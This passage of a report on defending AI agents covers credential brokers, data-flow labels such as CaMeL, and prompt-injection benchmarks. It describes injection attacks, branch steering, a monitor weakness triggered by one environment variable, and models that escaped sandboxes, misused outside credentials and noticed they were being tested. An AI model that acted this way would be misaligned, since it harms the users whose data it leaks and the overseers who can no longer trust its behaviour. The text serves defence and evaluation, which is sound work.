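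The broker has to be out of the agent's reach, and *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) takes this requirement further than most. It builds on OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents, in which a supervisor program checks network requests and inserts credentials. Airlock puts the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines, and the processor protects each machine's memory from the other and from the computer's main operating system (the host). Even if the agent took over its whole virtual machine or the host, it could not read the keys or change the rules.

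Suppose an agent queries a company's customer database. A helper program in its virtual machine intercepts the request and passes it to the supervisor, which checks the destination and type of request against the user's policy. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor opens the connection, replaces the placeholder key with the real one and returns the answer. Before opening each new encrypted connection, the supervisor records it in an external log that the agent can't alter. If the agent found another way onto the network, it would have no credentials to use there.

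Airlock doesn't stop the agent from misusing a service that the policy allows, and Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly exclude such misuse from their guarantees. An agent with a stand-in for the customer database key can still ask the supervisor to delete every record if the real key permits that. Least privilege therefore applies to the key as well, since a read-only key limits the damage. A service might also reveal the real key by accident, for instance by repeating the request in its reply. Some newer credentials reduce this risk because a copy is useless without something that stays with the supervisor.

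Brokers also protect only secrets that go into a request at a known place. They can't protect a medical letter that the user wants summarised, because the agent has to read it.

Airlock adds a modest delay. On 12 tasks, each run six times, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or by 7%, and to 95.0 seconds with the outside log. Most of that time was spent waiting for the model, so larger slowdowns elsewhere had little effect on the total. The agent's own work on the computer took 33% longer, and the connection between the two virtual machines carried less than half as much data per second as an ordinary local one. These figures are approximations from a development board, because no commercial processor had the required Arm features yet. Abdollahi and colleagues measured speed but argued for the security from the design, so it isn't known how well Airlock would withstand a determined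 attacker.

### Labels on data

Neither an allowlist nor a credential broker checks whether a particular piece of data should go to a particular person. A user might ask an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. The agent needs access to the mailbox and permission to send mail, and an attacker could plant an email that instructs it to forward other data to a stranger.

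Data-flow tracking attaches a label to each piece of data and updates the labels as the agent combines data. In Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, a label has two parts, the people who may read the data and how far the system trusts its origin:

label = (readers, trust)

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the readers they have in common and the lower of the two trust levels:

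(R₁, t₁) combined with (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

Suppose an agent compares a salary list from a trusted source, which only Ana and Ben may read, with figures from a public web page that nobody has checked. The comparison is labelled untrusted and readable only by Ana and Ben. The agent may send it to Ben but not to Carla, whatever instructions the web page contains. A rule can also forbid the agent from changing salaries based on the comparison, because part of it came from an untrusted page.

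### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines such labels with a design that Willison had proposed two years earlier. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a plan line by line:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes the whole plan as a short Python program.
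2. The interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores their results in variables that the privileged model never sees.
3. When the plan requires someone to read untrusted text, the interpreter gives it to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and values computed from it inherit the labels.
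5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

The labels are necessary because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks for Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him the time of a meeting. Text planted in the channel can't add a step to the program, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The label shows that the address came from an untrusted channel, so a policy against untrusted recipients blocks the message. The policy would also block the message if the address were really Bob's, unless someone had decided to trust the channel or approved the address.

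CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call, so a long task may fail at its last step. *CaMeLoT* adds an earlier check, which translates the program into a simplified map of everything it could do and looks for violations before anything runs. If the check finds one, the model can repair the plan. The map treats loops cautiously, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### How well CaMeL works, and what it costs

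According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the original result was the removal of nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a public test of agents that read planted instructions, with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to groups of cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks in each configuration.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
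|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The researchers switched off CaMeL's data policies for these tests, so the figures measure the effect of fixing the plan in advance but not the effect of the labels. Two older models account for almost all of the improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on its own, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that it might not resist attackers who adapt to it.

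The attacks that still worked when each agent ran CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' data from a database, where someone had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent then included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as its user's own words, so its privileged model added the outside email to its plan. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by passing instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool.

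On a second test, with 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by less than one further point. For someone using one of these two models, that is a large loss to accept for stopping attacks that rarely worked on AgentDojo. It may be worth accepting where a single leak would be very damaging, because CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

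### Labels that only tighten

Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model had to finish the plan before it saw any data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that lets the main model plan one step at a time. FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable only if reading it would restrict what the agent may do next. If the main model needs information from a hidden result, a quarantined model can read it and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for a planted instruction.

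FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but practical attacks succeeded when the policies were off. In the later tests without policies, CaMeL did much better than FIDES, probably because it fixes its plan before the untrusted text arrives. Under the same policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length.

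A basic agent does poorly under such policies because its label can only become stricter. Once it has read one untrusted page, everything it does counts as influenced by that page, and it may be unable to send an email for the rest of the session. APPA offers several ways to recover. A person or a rule can approve one exact call without loosening the label for later ones, or a trusted program can remove the sensitive parts of the data. The agent can also start a temporary copy of itself to read the page. The system discards the copy after it returns one answer from a fixed list. A malicious page can still make the copy choose the wrong answer, but can't make it return new instructions.

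Before a call runs, APPA also checks the label it would produce. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one operation, because a system that checked only the agent's current label would detect the confidential data only after the email was sent.

Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, in which agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks. Even if the runs were independent, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 0.2%. The lead author works for the software company Archestra, and the team wrote one of the two tests.

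### Tasks that CaMeL cannot serve

Some tasks require the agent to take its instructions from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete everything due today on a to-do list. The privileged model must read the list to write the plan, which lets anyone who can add an item give the model instructions.

Much of a coding agent's work has the same structure. An agent repairing a failing test reads the error message to decide which file to open, then reads that file to choose an edit. A plan written in advance would have to cover every likely error. AgentDojo covers office work, banking, travel and chat, so its results don't show how useful a coding agent would remain if it had to plan in advance.

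Agents that operate a screen face a similar problem. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote plans that covered many possible screen states. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four in AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, even with several attempts at each task.

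The plans also allowed what the researchers call branch steering, in which an attacker who can't add a branch to the plan tricks the agent into taking the wrong one. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice and send the agent to the attacker's site when it tries to dismiss the notice. Labels do little to prevent this. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a mouse click specifies only a position on the screen, which may mean "cancel" on one page and "delete" on another.

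COBRA, described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), checks the web requests and tool calls that result from an agent's clicks rather than the clicks themselves, whose meaning is less clear. It needs a description of what each website can do. Automatically generated descriptions contained every necessary operation for 18 of 25 tasks in one set and 18 of 26 in another. COBRA can't control desktop applications that don't use such requests.

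### Influence without copying

Labels can also fail to follow the data. Suppose a program sets an answer to "no", then reads a medical letter and changes the answer to "yes" if the letter mentions cancer. If the letter doesn't mention cancer, the answer stays "no", and CaMeL's interpreter may not give it the letter's label. Anyone who receives the "no" can still learn from it that the letter doesn't mention cancer. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this gap.

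Language models make such indirect influence common. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) argue that a tracker has to follow information that a model has reworded, that has affected a decision, or that returns from a memory file in a later session. Their system, NeuroTaint, traced these flows substantially better than FIDES on 400 scenarios they wrote themselves. It analyzes records of what an agent has already done, so it can help an investigator find a leak but can't block one.

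## How researchers test agents and their defences

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, so it depends on which attacks the testers tried and what they counted as success. AgentBouncer let through 10.59% of attacks and CaMeL 0.2%, but these figures come from different tests and don't show which system protects a user better.

### What a test has to specify

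A useful test specifies what the attacker can do, what the user asked for, which data the agent must protect, and what counts as a leak. Joos and Pradel do this for AgentBouncer. The attacker can use the four methods from their experiments, such as planted text and malicious tools, but can't alter the harness or the operating system, or listen to the traffic between the agent and the model provider. The user's tasks are honest requests to fix bugs. The protected data includes keys and passwords, which the agent may read but must never send to an untrusted server.

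Joos and Pradel trust the model provider, so a password that reaches only the provider doesn't count as leaked. If it did, an agent would fail the test as soon as it opened an environment file, even one it needed for its work. They also trust the user to submit a legitimate task, so their results don't cover cases like Anthropic's exercise with the deceived employee.

Testers can also count attacks at different stages. If planted text gets a model to output a command that would send a key to an attacker's server, the model has attempted the action. The action is complete only if the harness runs the command and the sandbox allows the connection. Even then, the attacker may receive nothing useful, for instance because a credential broker gave the agent a placeholder instead of the key. Counting attempts measures the model's behaviour, while counting keys received also measures the defences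 around it.

Anthropic's Siren test, published in November 2026, separates attempts to reach forbidden material from misuse of it. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic gave six Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something helpful outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 misused the outside material in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in 0.6% to 1.6%. Stating the rules of the environment explicitly reduced attempts.

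Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from what looks like a closely related test with more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Both sets of figures show a steep drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, but the rates in the second set are at least 50% higher, probably because the scenarios or the counting rules differed.

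### Successful attacks, completed tasks and false refusals

Most tests of a defence report some of these measures:

attack success rate = attacks that reached their goal ÷ attacks attempted

task completion rate = tasks completed ÷ tasks attempted

false refusal rate = harmless actions blocked ÷ harmless actions attempted

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate is meaningless without the other measures. In Joos and Pradel's example of a tool that secretly deletes a system file, LlamaGuard prevented the deletion only because it refused 31 of the agent's 39 harmless tool calls, so the agent never reached the malicious tool. AgentSpec refused seven harmless calls and still missed the attack.

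It also helps to measure task completion during an attack. Some attackers only want to stop the work, and a defence that ends the session at the first sign of an attack makes that easy. When AgentBouncer blocks an access, the program receives an ordinary permission error, and the agent can often still finish the user's task.

### One success in many attempts

An attacker can often try more than once. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others, the probability that all of k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

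1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1% and k = 100, this gives:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 1 − 0.366 ≈ 63%

So an attack that fails 99 times out of 100 is more likely than not to work at least once in 100 attempts. The formula also applies to a defence's errors. With AgentBouncer, 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed, so a session with 39 such calls would have about a 9% chance of at least one failure.

Published results for single and repeated attempts show that real attempts are not independent. Anthropic reports such results for Opus 4.7 on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports them for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on another Gray Swan benchmark, and the technology news site VentureBeat reports them for Opus 4.6 operating a desktop through the screen.

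| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Success predicted by the formula | Success observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Agent Red Teaming | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5 to 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect prompt injection | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, desktop control | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the risk in all three cases, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always works in one of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 99, its average success rate is 1%, but even after 100 attempts at each scenario the attacker has succeeded in only one.

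An attacker who learns from each failure, as Rehberger did with claude.ai, can do better than the formula predicts. Chance also affects the outcome. When McCarty retested the Nx malware, the same request gave different results.

The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on where the text is. Thousands of agents may read a popular web page, and each visit is a new attempt that requires nothing more from the attacker. A bug report may reach only one agent before someone deletes it.

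### AgentDojo and its successors

Much of this research builds on *AgentDojo* (2024), which contains 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains its design. The agent works in one of four simulated settings: a bank, a travel-booking service, the chat program Slack, or an office with email, calendar and files. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user may ask for a summary of unread emails to forward to a team leader, while one of the emails contains an instruction to send the user's calendar to an outside server.

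After each run, an ordinary program, rather than a language model, checks whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goal as if the user had asked for it. If the agent can't do it, its failure under attack doesn't show that it resisted. The collection has evidently grown, since a version described in 2026 has more than 900 pairs of tasks and attacks.

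AgentDojo's developers acknowledged that their attacks and defences were relatively simple. Peters-Gill and colleagues' runs without CaMeL showed that the attacks now have little effect on the strongest models. The benchmark also has no shell, so it can't test the easiest way for a coding agent to read a key.

Later tests are closer to the work of a local agent. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a model to check an agent's steps, uses a successor called AgentDyn. AgentDyn has longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and some of the outside text contains instructions that the agent should follow. A defence that makes an agent ignore all instructions in outside text may score well on a test where most such instructions are attacks, but it would fail a user who needs the agent to follow the setup steps in a project's README.

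StepGuard's developers also use AgentHarm, in which the user is the attacker and asks for help with fraud or cybercrime. The Nx malware similarly made direct requests to its victims' agents. Joos and Pradel's tests use real files and a real shell instead of simulated settings like AgentDojo's.

A model's ranking can depend on where the attack arrives. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in AgentDojo's four settings to see whether their rankings hold when the attack surface changes. The title suggests that a good result for one entry point is weak evidence about another.

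### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers write a fixed collection of attacks before they see the defence it will test, so even a large collection doesn't show how well the defence works against an attacker who studies it first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, using attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

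In the automated attacks, a program proposes several versions of an attack, tries them against the defended model and scores how close each came to the goal. It then changes the best versions and tries again. The researchers produced new versions by making random changes, training a second model to write attacks, and calculating which changes to the text would most affect the defended model's output. People also tried to break the defences by hand.

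Some of these methods require more access than most attackers have. For example, calculating the effect of each change requires the model's internal numbers, which companies like Anthropic and OpenAI keep secret. An attacker who plants text in a project may also never learn why an attempt failed. The adaptive rates therefore don't predict how often attacks on users will succeed, but they make the original near-zero rates poor evidence of safety, because those rates depended on the attacker not adapting to the defence.

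AgentBouncer's 10.59% figure comes from a test with fixed attacks. An adaptive test gives a more realistic figure, but a better attacker might still raise it. Defences like CaMeL's fixed plan are less exposed to adaptive attacks because they don't depend on the model resisting the attacker's text.

### Results in system cards

Developers report tests of new models in documents called system cards. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared how much developers disclosed about prompt injection and found large differences. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 covered tool use, coding, desktop control and browsing, with results for different numbers of attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks on its connections to outside services. Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3.

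The easiest figures to compare come from Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark, which ran the same test on models from several companies. Schneier on Security gives most of the values below, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives those for Opus 4.8.

| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
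| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

OpenAI's own test ranked its three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that planted instructions succeeded against Sol in 3.77% of attempts, Terra in 3.32% and Luna in 2.94%. OpenAI updated its card in August, after Schneier's post, and averaged results over its own test environments instead of allowing 15 attempts. Either difference might explain the reversal. Someone choosing between Sol and Luna for their resistance to prompt injection would draw opposite conclusions from the two tests.

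Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against GPT-6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time, but the rate for planted instructions matters far more for an agent that reads strangers' text. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), citing OpenAI's October card, reports that the model resisted 97.13% of planted instructions, so 2.87% worked. This may be an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77%, if OpenAI used the same attacks. OpenAI claims that its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

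A product usually adds safeguards around the model, such as a scanner for planted instructions. Anthropic reports several results with and without these safeguards. The table draws on VentureBeat, Anthropic's account of its browser defences, and two secondary summaries of its system cards, *Prompt Injection Robustness* and *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate*.

| Model | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
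|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Desktop, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser | 0.68% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, 129 environments | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The reported success rate for browser attacks is ten times higher for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5, probably because Anthropic counted differently. For Opus 4.5, it divided successful attacks by all attacks. The 80.41% for Opus 4.6 matches 119 out of 148, and Mythos Preview's 0.68% matches one out of 148, so these figures apparently give the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked.

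Safeguards helped Opus 4.6 much less on the desktop than in the browser. Its two desktop figures match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios. If so, a different outcome in one scenario would move the result by about seven percentage points.

Opus 5 then had a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of the scenarios the browser agent might face, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. But attackers don't choose scenarios at random, so they may find an attack that works sooner than that figure suggests.

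Attack success rates were low in the coding tests, which are the most relevant to users of coding agents. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Opus 4.6 worked in 200 attempts. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, attackers with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 2.09% of cases and against Fable 5 in 0.41%. It is unclear whether Opus 4.8 was weaker than Opus 4.6 or faced better attacks.

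These low rates are consistent with Forever Security's much higher ones because the benchmark tests text hidden in web pages and tool results, not instruction files that the model is supposed to obey.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. When tested without product safeguards, it helped with legitimate security work most often of the models compared and refused malicious requests least often, so reducing false refusals may have made it more likely to give harmful help.

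### Tests of boundaries and of whole products

System cards mostly measure how often a model gives in. Other tests measure whether the software around it would contain the damage.

| Kind of test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with fixed attacks | How often these attacks work, and how models differ on them | Attacks outside the collection |
| Adaptive attacks | How far success rises when the attacker keeps adjusting | What a better attacker could do |
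| Boundary test | Whether a route is open, whatever the model decides | How often an agent would take it, and routes nobody tried |
| Red-team exercise on a product | That a complete attack works under realistic conditions | How common such conditions are |
| Assessment inside the developer | Whether internal controls work as the company claims | Anything the assessors lacked the time or access to examine |

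A boundary test can use a script in place of the model, as Li and colleagues did in *Ring-0 by Default*. One success shows that a limit has a gap, but a failure is weaker evidence that the limit holds. For example, a test with only an ordinary account's rights inside Cowork's virtual machine would have missed the shared disk that Accomplish AI reached.

Red-team exercises on products reveal problems that no benchmark covers because nobody had thought of them. For PromptArmor's attack on Cowork, testing the model alone would have missed the proxy's part in the leak, and testing the proxy's site list would have shown that it worked as designed.

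Researchers can rarely use such exercises to estimate how often attacks succeed. Security companies also choose to publish the attacks that worked. A demonstration is good evidence that a product needs fixing, but users can't infer from it how likely they are to lose data.

### Assessment inside the companies

Outside evaluators usually test a model through the same kind of connection that a paying customer uses. They can't see how the developer monitors its own agents or what permissions those agents have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, including internal systems, documents and staff, usually with the evaluators working in the company's offices.

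The first such assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One was that changing a single environment variable caused the software to misclassify traffic from internal agents, so that this traffic was much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw would be "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. By Anderson's requirements, a monitor with this flaw is safe only if the agents cannot change the variable.

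METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating how the company's agents had escaped a sandbox during internal testing and broken into Hugging Face's live systems. On site, they could ask how OpenAI had compiled its data and request a more complete set of transcripts, but they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

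These assessments found things that no benchmark could have, but both were small. One person working for three weeks can find flaws but can't tell how many remain. Both assessments also examined agents that developers were using inside their own companies. The same kinds of controls protect a user's computer, but showing that Anthropic's internal monitoring works wouldn't show that Claude Code's sandbox does.

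Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments that cover monitoring, security controls and the model's own behaviour, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely make it look bad, and the evaluators would say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Serious problems would go to the board or another oversight body.

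Companies worry about trade secrets and about evidence that others could use against them in court. One option in the paper is an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. This might persuade more companies to take part, but the public would then see mainly the assessments that went well.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to embedded assessments, and Anthropic's chief executive has committed to an ongoing arrangement. As long as these assessments remain voluntary, the companies decide how much access to give the assessors.

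### Fake secrets, vendors and model updates

Tests normally use fake secrets, because real ones would put someone at risk. A program can search outgoing traffic for a fake key, but a search for the exact string misses it if the agent encodes the key or sends it in two halves, as in the attacks that got past Commey's system. Leaks from a medical letter are even harder to detect, because an agent can reveal the diagnosis without copying a single sentence. Tests that count only exact matches therefore underestimate leaks of private information.

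A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The drop from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandboxes could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. Anthropic also uses internal transcripts, outside testers and studies of the model's internal workings, partly to avoid depending on staged scenarios.

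Almost everyone who publishes these figures has an interest in the results, since model companies benefit from low attack success rates and security companies from high ones. Anthropic's models lead the Gray Swan comparison that Anthropic chose to publish, and OpenAI wrote both the attacks and the environments for its own test. The results may still be accurate, and Anthropic did disclose the 31.5% success rate for attacks on its unprotected browser agent. But an outsider can check a result properly only if the company also publishes the scenarios, the number of attempts and how it counts a successful attack.

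Even sound test results soon become outdated as developers release new models. In desktop tests without safeguards, a single attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 17.8% of attempts and against Mythos Preview, which followed within months, in 0.43%. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, seven weeks after Opus 5.5 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, six weeks after the card with GPT-6 Sol's result.

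An update can also make an agent less secure, and the harness may change while the model stays the same. For example, moving Cowork's file tools out of the virtual machine changed what a mistake in a permission check could expose. Researchers have to repeat a test with the current model, harness and settings to find out whether an old result still applies.
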